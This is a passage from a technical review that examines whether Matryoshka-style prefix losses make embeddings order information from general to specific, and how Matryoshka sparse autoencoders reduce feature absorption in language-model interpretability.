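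*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) shows that this holds for any number of equally common classes when each example has one correct label. All the distinctions among the classes then have equal strength. If half of the classes have R times as many examples as the rest, the strengths are √R among the common classes, √((R + 1)/2) between common and rare classes, and 1 among the rare classes. With R = 10, these are about 3.2, 2.3 and 1. The broadest split, between the common half and the rare half, therefore comes second.

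They also trained a small network on images of digits, with 100 examples of each of two classes and 10 of each of two others. As the strengths predict, it learned to separate the common classes first and was still confusing the rare ones with each other late in training.

Training only on coarse labels would favour general distinctions, but the network might then never learn the specific ones. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves this for simplified hierarchical data with only easy training examples. A network trained on coarse labels almost never learns the fine features, even with as much data and time as is practical, whereas one trained on fine labels learns both coarse and fine features.

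*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared networks trained on broad labels and networks trained on fine labels with recordings of brain activity, keeping various numbers of principal components from each. Training on broad labels arranged the images differently, rather than just removing dimensions from the fine-label representation. A short prefix of a fine-label representation may therefore be a poor substitute for a representation trained on broad labels.

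### Why hierarchical data favour broad distinctions

The main theoretical support for premise 3 comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They wanted to explain why children usually learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can move or fly. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, and is trained to minimise squared error.

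An SVD breaks the table of items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with the properties that vary along it, and its singular value s measures how strong this association is. When training starts from very small weights, the time needed to learn a mode is approximately

(τ/s) × ln(s/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the mode's initial strength. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, a mode with twice the strength takes half as long. In a network with only one layer of weights, the time is τ × ln(s/ε), so the network learns all the modes at almost the same time.

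The smallest dataset in the paper contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the animals share another, the plants share a third, and each item also has a property of its own. The squared strengths of the four modes are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 1 : 1. The 3 is for the contrast between animals and plants, and the 1s are for the contrasts within each pair, so the animal–plant contrast is √3 ≈ 1.7 times as strong as the finer ones.

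The strongest mode, with value 7, mostly represents what the four items have in common, so it does not distinguish animals from plants. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found that people, linear networks and convolutional networks all showed a corresponding early bias towards the average answer on a hierarchical task. Centring the data removes this shared mode.

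For larger taxonomies, Saxe and colleagues generate properties by a branching process. Each property starts at the top of a tree as present or absent, with equal probability, and passes down to the items at the bottom, with a small chance of switching at every branch. Items that separate lower in the tree therefore share more properties. They prove that modes for broader distinctions are always stronger in such data. With eight items, three levels of two-way splits and a 10% chance of switching, the squared strengths are proportional to 1.41 for the top split, 0.82 for the middle ones and 0.36 for the bottom ones.

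This theory explains when a network learns each distinction. It doesn't fix the distinction's position among the hidden units, as an ordered representation does, because those units can rotate freely, like those of an ordinary linear autoencoder. But the strengths that determine when the network learns each mode also determine which modes a small network should keep. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network with k hidden units has the lowest possible error if it keeps the k strongest modes. Adding a loss at every prefix length would therefore arrange the modes in the order in which the ordinary network learns them.

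The result assumes a linear network, squared-error loss, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally strong. The input condition holds if each item has its own input unit. It also holds exactly for whitened data, which have been rescaled to remove correlations (*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, 2013). The result about time also requires small initial weights and slow learning, but these don't affect which code has the lowest prefix losses.

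The branching assumption matters most for generality because it makes items less similar the farther apart they are in the tree. The theory also assumes that all items are equally common. The general contrast came first in the four-item example under these same conditions, so the theory shows what follows if data have this structure, not that real data have it.

Saxe and colleagues give counterexamples. They calculate a category's squared strength by taking one member, adding up its similarity to every member of the category, including itself, and subtracting its total similarity to the members of a neighbouring category. If birds and fish tend to have opposite properties, the subtraction strengthens the bird–fish distinction, while "animal" becomes weaker because its members are less alike. A middle level of the taxonomy can then be the strongest. They suggest this explains why people name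 a picture as "bird" faster than as "animal" or "robin". Properties that don't follow the taxonomy, such as being male or female, form separate modes.

A single extra property can also change what a mode means. Saxe and colleagues added "brightly coloured" to the four-item dataset and gave it to the canary and the rose. The squared strengths become about 8.2, 3, 1.8 and 1. The animal–plant contrast is unaffected, but the next mode now groups the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, even though none of the salmon's own properties changed. The two original within-pair contrasts were equally strong, so any small addition could determine how they combined.

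### Evidence from other networks

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) considers inputs that have their own structure. In its linear network, a mode's rate of growth is proportional to its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. If the animal–plant mode is three times as strong as a finer mode in the targets but only a quarter as strong in the inputs, and both start at the same size, it starts growing at 3 × ¼ = 0.75 times the finer mode's rate. In networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the inputs matter more and the targets less. The paper studies two crossed properties, shape and colour, so applying its result to taxonomies is an extrapolation. Still, the result suggests how a classifier could learn broad distinctions first even when its labels treat all classes alike, since pictures of animals may resemble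 one another more than they resemble pictures of furniture.

Malashin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that this happens in practice. Their ResNet-50 reached 95% of its final accuracy on the three broad groups after 6 passes through the training data, but needed 64 passes for random groups of the same sizes. Both tasks have only three possible answers, so the difference must come from which classes are grouped together. Smaller categories took longer to learn. They found a similar pattern in a text classifier and on another set of images.

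One possible explanation is that networks learn low spatial frequencies first, which are enough to recognise broad categories. Malashin and colleagues tested this and found that early accuracy on the broad groups depended on fine image detail as much as later accuracy did. They suggest instead that classes in the same category share features, so the network gets more practice at detecting them. This explanation relies on how often the features occur, which the experiment does not separate from how general they are.

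The taxonomy also became less visible late in training. The correlation between distances in the network's final layers and distances in WordNet, a large database of is-a relations, peaked at about 0.6 halfway through training and then declined. The decline fits the four-way classification example, because a loss that treats all classes as equally different eventually pushes them equally far apart.

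Evidence from language models is mixed. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". It learned to separate animals from plants within 20 passes through the data, and learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between passes 40 and 200. Their proof that stronger modes are learned first requires squared error, but they trained the transformer with the usual classification loss.

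The pattern was less clear on ordinary text. In samples from children's stories and Wikipedia, the individual modes mostly had no clear meaning. Combinations of the five to seven strongest modes separated out groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers, so much of the early structure was grammatical. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, likewise found that a language model learned parts of speech before topics. "Verb" is a general concept in a taxonomy of words but does not appear in a taxonomy of animals and plants. Predicting that the next word is a verb may lower a language model's loss more than identifying that the text is about animals.

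These experiments measured when a network learned a distinction, not which of its units represented it.

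## Whether short embedding prefixes carry the general distinctions

If the first coordinates of an embedding stand for general concepts, a short prefix should still separate animals from vehicles even when it is too short to separate terriers from spaniels. Researchers have found something like this pattern in finished embeddings. But short vectors with no internal order can show it too, so the strength of the evidence depends on what each study compared the prefixes with.

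### Thirty-one answers instead of a thousand

The earliest evidence comes from the original MRL experiments on ImageNet. Kusupati and colleagues used WordNet to pick 30 groups of classes, such as "insect", "furniture" and "building", and added a reject option as a 31st answer. They measured how often each prefix gave the right group. The last column below is the error rate for groups divided by the error rate for classes.

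| Length | Accuracy, 1,000 classes | Accuracy, 31 groups | Share of errors that cross groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.6% | 85.6% | 43% |
| 16 | 73.5% | 88.7% | 43% |
| 64 | 75.8% | 89.8% | 42% |
| 256 | 76.5% | 90.1% | 42% |
| 2,048 | 76.8% | 90.2% | 42% |

Cutting the embedding from 2,048 numbers to 8 lowers accuracy by 10.2 percentage points on the classes but only 4.6 on the groups. Kusupati and colleagues conclude that MRL "naturally captures the underlying hierarchy of the class labels".

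The last column, however, suggests that truncation blurred broad and narrow distinctions in about the same proportion. It assumes that both accuracies come from the same predictions on the same pictures, so that every wrong group is also a wrong class. If the shortest prefix had lost only specific distinctions, all its extra mistakes would have stayed within groups, and the share of mistakes that cross groups would have fallen to 29%, but it stayed at 42–43%. Group accuracy fell by fewer points because fewer mistakes crossed groups to begin with.

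More than half of the wrong answers are still in the right group, far more than if they were random. The embedding therefore reflects the taxonomy, but about equally at every length.

Fixed-feature models also lose less accuracy on the groups than on the classes as they get smaller. These networks have no prefix losses, so ordering cannot be the cause. Kusupati and colleagues attribute this to "tight information bottlenecks", meaning that a network limited to a few numbers keeps the information needed for coarse classification. MRL is more accurate than the fixed-feature models on the groups, but at 8 numbers it is also more accurate on the 1,000 classes, so its lead on the groups does not suggest a particular advantage on broad categories.

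The groups also vary in breadth. The list contains "canine" as well as "terrier", "hound" and "sheepdog", so confusing two kinds of dog can count as a mistake between groups. Prefix length affected even groups of similar breadth differently. Accuracy on garments rose by up to 11% when the prefix grew from 8 numbers to 16, while 8 numbers were already enough to recognise most songbirds. Kusupati and colleagues attribute the songbird result to the clear contrast between the bird and its background, which is unrelated to how general the category is.

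### Twelve small hierarchies

Shen, Farhadi and Kusupati (2023), two of whom had worked on MRL, ran a more direct test in *Are "Hierarchical" Visual Representations Hierarchical?* They built 12 collections of ImageNet pictures, each with 10 or 17 superclasses and two subclasses per superclass. The superclass "bear", for example, contains sloth bears and American black bears.

Shen and colleagues clustered the embeddings without using labels, setting the number of clusters to the number of superclasses in one test and subclasses in another. They scored the clusters by how well they matched the true groups, and compared MRL prefixes with fixed-feature models and with ordinary 2,048-dimensional embeddings shortened by PCA.

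| Collections | Matching subclasses | Matching superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 controls, each from one large branch, such as animals | MRL best above 64 numbers | No difference |
| 5 varied, from the whole taxonomy | MRL better than fixed-feature, but no better than PCA above 128 numbers | MRL worse than both at long lengths |
| 4 fine-grained, each from a smaller branch, such as mammals | MRL better than fixed-feature above 128 numbers, about level with PCA from 128 to 512 | Same as for subclasses |

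In the control collections, MRL led on subclasses rather than superclasses, and only at longer lengths. If prefix losses made short vectors more general, its lead should have been largest on superclasses at short lengths. Shen and colleagues conclude that MRL embeddings are not inherently better than ordinary ones at capturing hierarchy. They suggest that MRL helps when classes are hard to separate, which would explain the fine-grained results.

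This is fairly strong evidence that prefix losses do not add a general preference for broad categories, at least in this ResNet50. However, Shen and colleagues did not compare different coordinates of the same vector, so the early coordinates of an MRL embedding could still carry broader distinctions than the late ones.

### Early coordinates in three text models

*Peeling the Matryoshka*, by Kim and Joe, compares different coordinates of the same vector. Kim and Joe tested three MRL models built for text search: Nomic, jina-v3 and Qwen3-Embedding. The models have different architectures and between 137 and 600 million parameters. The tests used a Wikipedia taxonomy of 8,033 concepts with three levels of labels and an arXiv taxonomy of 61 research subjects with two levels.

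The measure is neighbour purity, the number of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space that have the same label as the item. It was calculated for prefixes of different lengths and for two controls at each length, one that shuffles the coordinates before truncation and one that keeps the last coordinates.

The prefixes did better than the shuffled coordinates in 42 of 50 combinations of length and taxonomic level for Nomic, 50 of 55 for jina-v3 and 49 of 55 for Qwen3. These counts understate the result because they include the full length, where both methods keep every coordinate and must tie. For jina-v3 and Qwen3, the 55 combinations are 11 lengths at five levels, so five are ties. Without the ties, the prefixes did better in all 50 comparisons for jina-v3 and 49 of 50 for Qwen3.

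The sign tests exaggerate the certainty. Kim and Joe report probabilities as low as one in ten billion that chance would produce so many wins, but that calculation treats the combinations as independent. They aren't, because a prefix of 128 numbers contains the prefix of 64, and all the lengths use the same concepts. The data are closer to six observations (three models on two taxonomies), which all agree.

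Kim and Joe conclude that MRL training arranges meaning from coarse to fine along the vector, even though it never uses a taxonomy. There is a good case for this reading, because the result holds for three encoders and the measure needs no further training that could introduce a hierarchy. The shuffled vectors are as short as the prefixes, so a bottleneck alone cannot explain the difference, although it could on ImageNet.

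The contrastive training loss at short lengths could reward general distinctions more than the classification loss on ImageNet does. A short prefix has to distinguish the right document from a batch of mostly unrelated ones, and encoding the broad subject would often be enough.

But Kim and Joe plot the size of the prefixes' advantage over other coordinates only at the deepest level of each taxonomy (7,124 classes for Wikipedia). The plot shows that early coordinates are better than others at identifying narrow categories. The prefixes also did better at the broader levels, but this would also happen if training simply put the most useful information of every kind first. If the coordinates were ordered from general to specific, the advantage would have to be larger for the 33 broadest Wikipedia classes than for the 7,124 narrowest.

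Kim and Joe also compare the levels using η², the share of a coordinate's variance that lies between classes. For Nomic on Wikipedia, the average η² rises from 0.058 at the broadest level to 0.159 and then 0.364 at the next two, and it rises with depth for every model on both taxonomies. These averages cover all the coordinates, so they don't show how η² varies with a coordinate's position in the embedding.

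The increase in η² is also almost guaranteed, because splitting a class into smaller ones can never lower η², and it would be 1 if every class had a single member. Kim and Joe warn against comparing the size of η² across levels because the levels have such unequal numbers of classes, and they present it only as a check that the models agree.

### Trees from different lengths

Kim and Joe also trained a small linear layer, called a probe, to recover the taxonomy from Nomic's embeddings. The probe turns each concept into 128 non-negative numbers. Training pushes each of a parent's numbers to be no larger than the child's corresponding number. The score for a proposed parent and child is the sum of the squared amounts by which the parent's numbers exceed the child's.

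If each word had two numbers instead of 128, "animal" might be (1, 0) and "bird" (2, 3). The score for "animal" as the parent of "bird" would be 0, while the score for the reverse would be 1² + 3² = 10. An algorithm finds the tree with the lowest total score.

The probe was trained on 80% of the Wikipedia taxonomy's links, then applied to both taxonomies. On a measure of overall structural similarity that runs from 0 to 1, its results scored 0.885 for Wikipedia and 0.931 for arXiv, which it had never seen. But it found only 18 of the 60 true arXiv links and about 11% of the Wikipedia ones, so it recovers the general shape of a taxonomy much better than it identifies a concept's parent.

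When Kim and Joe extracted trees at five prefix lengths, 99% of the concepts changed parents. The trees from 64 and 768 numbers shared only 1.8% of their combined links, and even those from 512 and 768 shared only 17.8%. These results suggest that longer prefixes do more than add detail, which we would expect to fill in the lower branches and leave the upper ones in place.

Kim and Joe interpret the trees as different, complementary hierarchies. In their main example, the branch under "Mathematics" grows from 1 concept at 64 numbers to 19 at 256 and 68 at 768, which they describe as fine detail unfolding. However, each tree contains all 8,033 concepts, so a mathematical concept missing from the branch at 64 numbers is somewhere else in the tree, not merged into "Mathematics". The short prefix has probably misplaced it, so the small branch is not a coarse summary of the large one.

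The changes in parents between embedding lengths are not strong evidence against a coarse-to-fine order either. In the best Wikipedia configuration, only about 17% of the tree's links were correct, and incorrect links are unlikely to reappear at another length. A better test would check whether correct links near the top of the taxonomy appear at shorter lengths than those near the bottom.

Scores for matching links are also no higher with short prefixes. They rise from 0.463 with 64 numbers to 0.551 with 512, then fall to 0.479 with all 768. Kim and Joe say this matches a coarse-to-fine gradient. The fall at the end suggests that the last third of the vector interferes with the probe, but the shortest prefix has the lowest score.

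### Which of two concepts is broader

*Peeling the Matryoshka* reports that a simple measure on raw prefixes, with no probe, identifies the more general concept in a parent-child pair 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rises to 91.3% when the concepts are at least two levels apart.

The embeddings therefore contain information about how general a concept is, as well as which concepts are related. This does not show that the information is concentrated in the early coordinates, because Kim and Joe do not report the same measure for shuffled or late coordinates. Word frequency may also explain part of the result, since names of broad categories, such as "Science", tend to be shorter and more common than names of narrow ones.

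Kim and Joe also tested whether parents have smaller values than their children on the raw coordinates, as they do after the probe is applied. The raw coordinates did no better than randomly rotated ones. The embedding's individual axes therefore don't represent is-a relations by giving more general concepts smaller values, though a whole prefix may still hold information about these relations.

### A gap between first and random coordinates

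*Peeling the Matryoshka* argues that embeddings have a semantic order because their first coordinates outperform random ones. *TESSERA v2* (2026) disputes that inference. Its models turn a year of satellite observations of one spot on the ground into 128 numbers, which users can cut to 64, 32 or 16.

One version applied prefix losses during self-supervised training, which uses no labels. On seven classification tasks, such as identifying land cover or tree species, the first 16 numbers of its embeddings scored 0.059 higher than 16 chosen at random, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gap fell to 0.039 with 32 numbers and 0.018 with 64.

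The paper attributes this gap to unequal training. The first 16 coordinates were included in four prefix losses and the last 64 in only one, and their gradients differed by a factor of 3.9. The early coordinates also varied about twice as much as the late ones. The paper concludes that the early coordinates were trained harder but did not acquire a semantic order.

That explanation is only partly convincing, because prefix losses always create an order by including early coordinates in more of the losses than later ones. The early coordinates were more useful for the tasks, but the paper is right that this can happen without the coordinates being ordered from general to specific.

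The second version learned from a much larger model, using each prefix to predict that model's full embedding. Its prefixes were more accurate, but its first coordinates beat random ones by at most 0.018. That small gap suggests that this version is not the one with a genuine semantic order, although *TESSERA v2* describes it that way.

The same paper scores this second version on coarse and fine labels for crops in California. Cutting the embedding from 128 numbers to 16 lowered the coarse score from 0.555 to 0.460 and the fine score from 0.509 to 0.407. The losses are 0.095 and 0.102, so the short prefix preserved the coarse distinctions very slightly better than the fine ones, if at all.

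Some claims about hierarchy have even weaker evidence. *Franca* (2025), which presents a vision model with nested embeddings, cites the smooth decline in quality at shorter lengths as qualitative support for hierarchical learning. But the quality of ordinary embeddings also declines smoothly when they are shortened, as in the tests by Tsukagoshi and Sasano.

### Building the hierarchy in

A designer who wants broad distinctions in the early coordinates can write the loss to put them there. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, did this to group news articles by theme, topic and story. Their data are article pairs that people rated on a four-step scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". Hanley and Durumeric made the definition of a correct match stricter as the prefix got longer, whereas standard MRL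 uses the same definition at every length.

The table shows how well the embeddings grouped articles at each level. The ordinary model uses the same encoder, data and clustering method, but no prefix losses.

| Prefix | Pairs that count as similar | Intended level | Score (F1) | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | All except "very dissimilar" | Theme | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| 384 | "Somewhat similar" and "very similar" | Topic | 0.816 | 0.775 |
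| 768 | Only "very similar" | Story | 0.795 | 0.752 |

The method improved the grouping at every level, though it helped least with themes, the broadest. The difference between short and full-length embeddings is clearer in Hanley and Durumeric's second measure, which compares the similarity of two embeddings with people's ratings across the whole scale. The correlation was 0.799 with 192 numbers but only 0.676 with all 768. Training at full length treated two articles on the same topic as dissimilar unless they covered the same event, so the full embedding captured looser connections less well.

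This hierarchy came from the definitions Hanley and Durumeric chose. If they had given the strictest definition to the shortest prefix, the same method would have trained that prefix to distinguish individual stories. Their results show that engineers can make prefixes correspond to broad and narrow groups, but not that standard MRL does so without such definitions. They also compared their model with ordinary training, not standard MRL, so we do not know how much of the improvement came from changing the definition with prefix length.

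### A test that would decide

Each of the main studies is missing at least one of the comparisons needed to show that prefix training orders coordinates by generality.

| Study | Random coordinates of the same vector | Fixed-feature models | Size of the advantage on broad and narrow labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusupati and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Peeling the Matryoshka* | Yes | No | Narrow only |
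| *TESSERA v2* | Yes | No | No |

A decisive test would measure whether the prefix's advantage over both random coordinates and fixed-feature models grows as the labels get broader. The first comparison shows whether position matters, and the second shows whether prefix losses add anything to what a network would learn anyway with so few coordinates.

For example, a full embedding might get 90% on both a set of broad two-way contrasts and a set of narrow ones. With only its first 8 numbers, the results might follow either of these invented patterns.

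| Accuracy with 8 numbers | Pattern A: broad | Pattern A: narrow | Pattern B: broad | Pattern B: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRL prefix | 86% | 78% | 86% | 78% |
| Random coordinates | 76% | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Fixed-feature model | 85% | 77% | 80% | 77% |

The prefix does better on broad contrasts than on narrow ones in both patterns. In pattern A, its advantage is 10 points over random coordinates and 1 point over the fixed-feature model for both kinds of contrast. In pattern B, its advantage over random coordinates is 16 points for broad contrasts and 10 for narrow ones, and its advantage over the fixed-feature model is 6 points for broad contrasts and 1 for narrow ones. Only pattern B would support the claim that prefix training puts general distinctions first, because only there is the prefix's advantage larger for broad contrasts.

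It could also be that only one of the two advantages grows with breadth. If only the advantage over random coordinates grew, the early coordinates would be the more general ones, but a small network would learn the same distinctions without prefix losses. If only the advantage over fixed-feature models grew, prefix training would have made broad distinctions easier to recover from any small set of coordinates.

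If every contrast is two-way, the number of possible answers stays the same. The contrasts should also be matched for difficulty, because broad ones are usually easier. A broad contrast can be made harder, for example by using pictures of whales and sharks to test mammals against fish, and some narrow contrasts are easy, such as zebras against horses. Researchers should do the matching with a separate ordinary network, so that chance errors in the model under test do not influence which contrasts they choose.

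Matching difficulty also avoids a problem with the ImageNet groups. Accuracy fell by fewer percentage points on the broad labels than on the narrow ones, but both error rates rose by a little under half. When two tasks start from different accuracies, which one appears to get worse can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

Frequency is harder to control, because researchers can match it only by comparing different branches of the taxonomy. For example, they could train a model on a few pictures each of many kinds of reptile and many pictures of one dog breed, so that the broad category (reptiles) is as common as the narrow one (the breed). This requires training new models, because the data behind a finished model is fixed.

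The test would also need several training runs and many random sets of coordinates, all drawn from outside the prefix. An easier first step is already possible for text. Kim and Joe's win counts cover every level of both taxonomies, so they must have the neighbour purities for both broad and narrow labels. Plotting the advantage over shuffled coordinates at each level would show whether it grows as the labels get broader, though the labels would not be matched for difficulty or frequency.

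## Nested dictionaries for model activations

Researchers also use prefix losses in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they train to interpret the internals of language models. The purpose is usually to stop a large dictionary from losing general concepts as it gains specific ones, and seldom to shorten a code.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

For each token of text, a language model passes a vector of activations from layer to layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 numbers. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because the model seems to represent far more features (properties of the text, such as "this word starts with S") than the vector has numbers. The model can fit the extra features by storing them as directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

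An SAE tries to recover these directions. It learns a dictionary of vectors, usually many more than the activation vector has coordinates, and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries, and f holds one non-negative activation for each. An entry together with its activation is called a latent. The biases b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and the function σ sets most of the activations to zero. If one latent represents French text and another represents legal language, a French contract should activate both, and the reconstruction x̂ then includes both entries, each multiplied by its activation.

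Some SAEs penalize the sum of the activations to keep the number of active latents low, while others fix the number directly. BatchTopK, for example, keeps the B × K largest activations in a batch of B tokens, so the average token has K active latents but a complicated one can have more.

The code of an ordinary autoencoder can be rotated freely. Sparsity largely removes this freedom, because a rotated code would usually need more active latents, but it does not order the latents.

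### How sparsity breaks up general features

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but its latents tend to become narrower, an effect called feature splitting. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of the new latents is easy to understand, but someone who wants to know whether the model represents punctuation in general will no longer find a latent for it.

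Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists but fails to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". Another latent fires on "short" instead. Its dictionary entry has a component in the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

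To check that this affected the model's output, they asked the model for the word's first letter and set individual latents to zero. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's entry, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore taken over encoding the first letter as well as the word.

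They count a token as absorbed if a linear classifier on the raw activations correctly predicts its first letter, the SAE's main latents for that letter are all inactive, and another latent whose direction partly overlaps with the letter's has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature.

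A two-feature example shows why sparsity has this effect. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction of a general feature (the parent) and c is the direction of a specific one (the child). The child never occurs without the parent, so the only inputs are p and p + c. Suppose they are equally common.

| Dictionary entries | Active latents for p | Active latents for p + c | Average |
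|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| p and "p + c" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly. The second uses fewer active latents, so training for sparsity favours it, although its parent latent does not activate whenever the child is present.

Training with a penalty on activations can also move an SAE gradually from no absorption to full absorption, without its reconstruction ever getting worse. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which the second entry is c + δp, and the first latent's activation on p + c is 1 − δ. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and the sum of the activations on p + c falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ increases. Their proof lets the second entry grow longer than 1, which makes its activation smaller than it would be at length 1. If we rescale the entry to length 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still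 falls, from 2 to about 1.41.

### Adding prefix losses

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add a reconstruction loss for several prefixes of the dictionary. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the bias, a Matryoshka SAE minimises

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the chosen lengths m,

plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. In the main experiment, the lengths are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder runs once per token, and every prefix uses the same activations, so a latent cannot fire for one prefix and stay silent for another.

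This penalizes absorption. Suppose the child is now present in only a fifth of the inputs, and there are two latents, with prefix losses at lengths 1 and 2. If the entries are p and c, the first latent alone reconstructs p perfectly and misses c in a fifth of cases, an average error of 0.2. If the entries are p and "p + c", the first latent is inactive when the input is p + c. The first prefix then misses the entire vector, whose squared length is 2, and the average error doubles to 0.4. Absorption still reduces the average number of active latents from 1.2 to 1, but it now lowers the total loss only if the sparsity penalty exceeds 1 per active latent.

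The protection depends on the child being the rarer case. If p and p + c are equally common, a dictionary with p + c as its first latent and p as its second has the same first-prefix error, 0.5, as one with p first and c second, and it needs fewer active latents.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child could be present only if its parent was. They gave a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE 20 latents each. Parent latents stopped firing when their children fired in the standard SAE, but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE, whose dictionary entries closely matched the true directions. The test was favourable in that each SAE had as many latents as the data had features. A language model almost certainly has more features than an SAE has latents, though nobody knows how many.

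They found the same contrast in a small transformer trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a female-words latent that also fired on "Lily".

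### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The main comparison uses activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, and 500 million training tokens. The results below are for an average of 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

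For anyone who wants to interpret the latents, a tenfold drop in absorption is worth losing two points of explained variance. Training took about 50% longer. When Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructed activations back into the language model, its predictions were about as good as with BatchTopK reconstructions, at least when more latents were active.

The absorption test covers only first letters, however. These 26 features are common, fit easily in a prefix of 2,048 latents, and form a hierarchy based on spelling. The test does not show how well the method preserves rarer general features or categories of meaning.

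A broader test used 35 yes-or-no tasks to measure how well the single best latent could identify a profession, sentiment, language, programming language or news topic. The Matryoshka SAE beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level and was the best of the seven designs when few latents were active.

The Matryoshka SAE had a clearer lead on two tests of concept removal. It scored considerably higher than all the alternatives on both, so its latents were better at isolating individual concepts. In the first test, the researchers trained a classifier of professions on biased data, in which profession and gender always went together. They removed the latents that encoded gender and measured how well the classifier then identified professions. In the second, they removed the latents for one class and checked whether the classifier for that class got worse while the others stayed the same.

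The Matryoshka SAE's dictionary entries also had less in common with one another than the BatchTopK SAE's. SAEs sometimes combine independent features, such as "red" and "triangle", into one latent. To look for shared parts, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the dictionary entries. It explained 55% of the variance among the BatchTopK entries and 42% among the Matryoshka entries.

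The large gains came from tests on one language model and did not extend to models trained only on board games. The board-game test has the clearest right answers, because researchers know the true position of every piece and therefore what the latents should represent. The Matryoshka SAE was no better than the others at covering the known board features or reconstructing the board, and it got somewhat worse with 150 or more active latents. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 is a large number for a chess model with only 512 coordinates, which may explain the decline but not the lack of improvement at lower numbers. Perhaps board positions contain few of the nested features that SAEs absorb.

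### Changing the weights and the number of prefixes

The standard method weights all the prefix losses equally. Bussmann and colleagues also tried weighting each loss in proportion to the number of latents its prefix adds, which shifts the emphasis to the full dictionary. The language model's predictions from the reconstructions then matched its predictions from BatchTopK reconstructions, but absorption and the removal of gender information got worse. An ordinary SAE is the extreme case, with all the weight on the full length, so the choice of weights is a tradeoff between reconstruction quality and keeping general features.

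The number of prefixes has a similar effect. Using three prefixes instead of five improved the language model's predictions but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions much worse and the latents harder to explain. Drawing the prefix lengths at random, which is closer to nested dropout, gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from fixed lengths.

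In another variant, they kept the gradients from longer prefixes from reaching earlier latents. This lowered absorption when few latents were active but made probing and concept removal worse. The early latents evidently benefit from training as part of the larger dictionary, much as short MRL prefixes seemed to benefit from the longer ones.

### Feature hedging

A short prefix has too few latents for all the features in the data. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a latent in such a small dictionary mixes in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. Even a perfectly trained SAE does this, because the mixture reconstructs the data better than the pure feature.

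In the two-feature example, suppose p and p + c are equally common again, but the dictionary has only one entry and there is no bias. Let the entry be d = cos θ · p + sin θ · c, which has length 1. The best activation for an input x is the dot product d·x, and the squared error is then ‖x‖² − (d·x)². Averaged over the two inputs, this is

1 − ½cos²θ − ½sin 2θ.

The minimum is where tan 2θ = 2, at an angle of about 32 degrees from p.

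| Single entry | Error on p | Error on p + c | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| p + c, scaled to length 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85p + 0.53c | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The best single latent therefore differs substantially from the true general feature, p. It is the first principal direction of the data, calculated without subtracting the mean. A sparsity penalty does not bring the latent back to p, because the child feature, c, never occurs without p, and including some of c therefore does not make the latent fire on more inputs.

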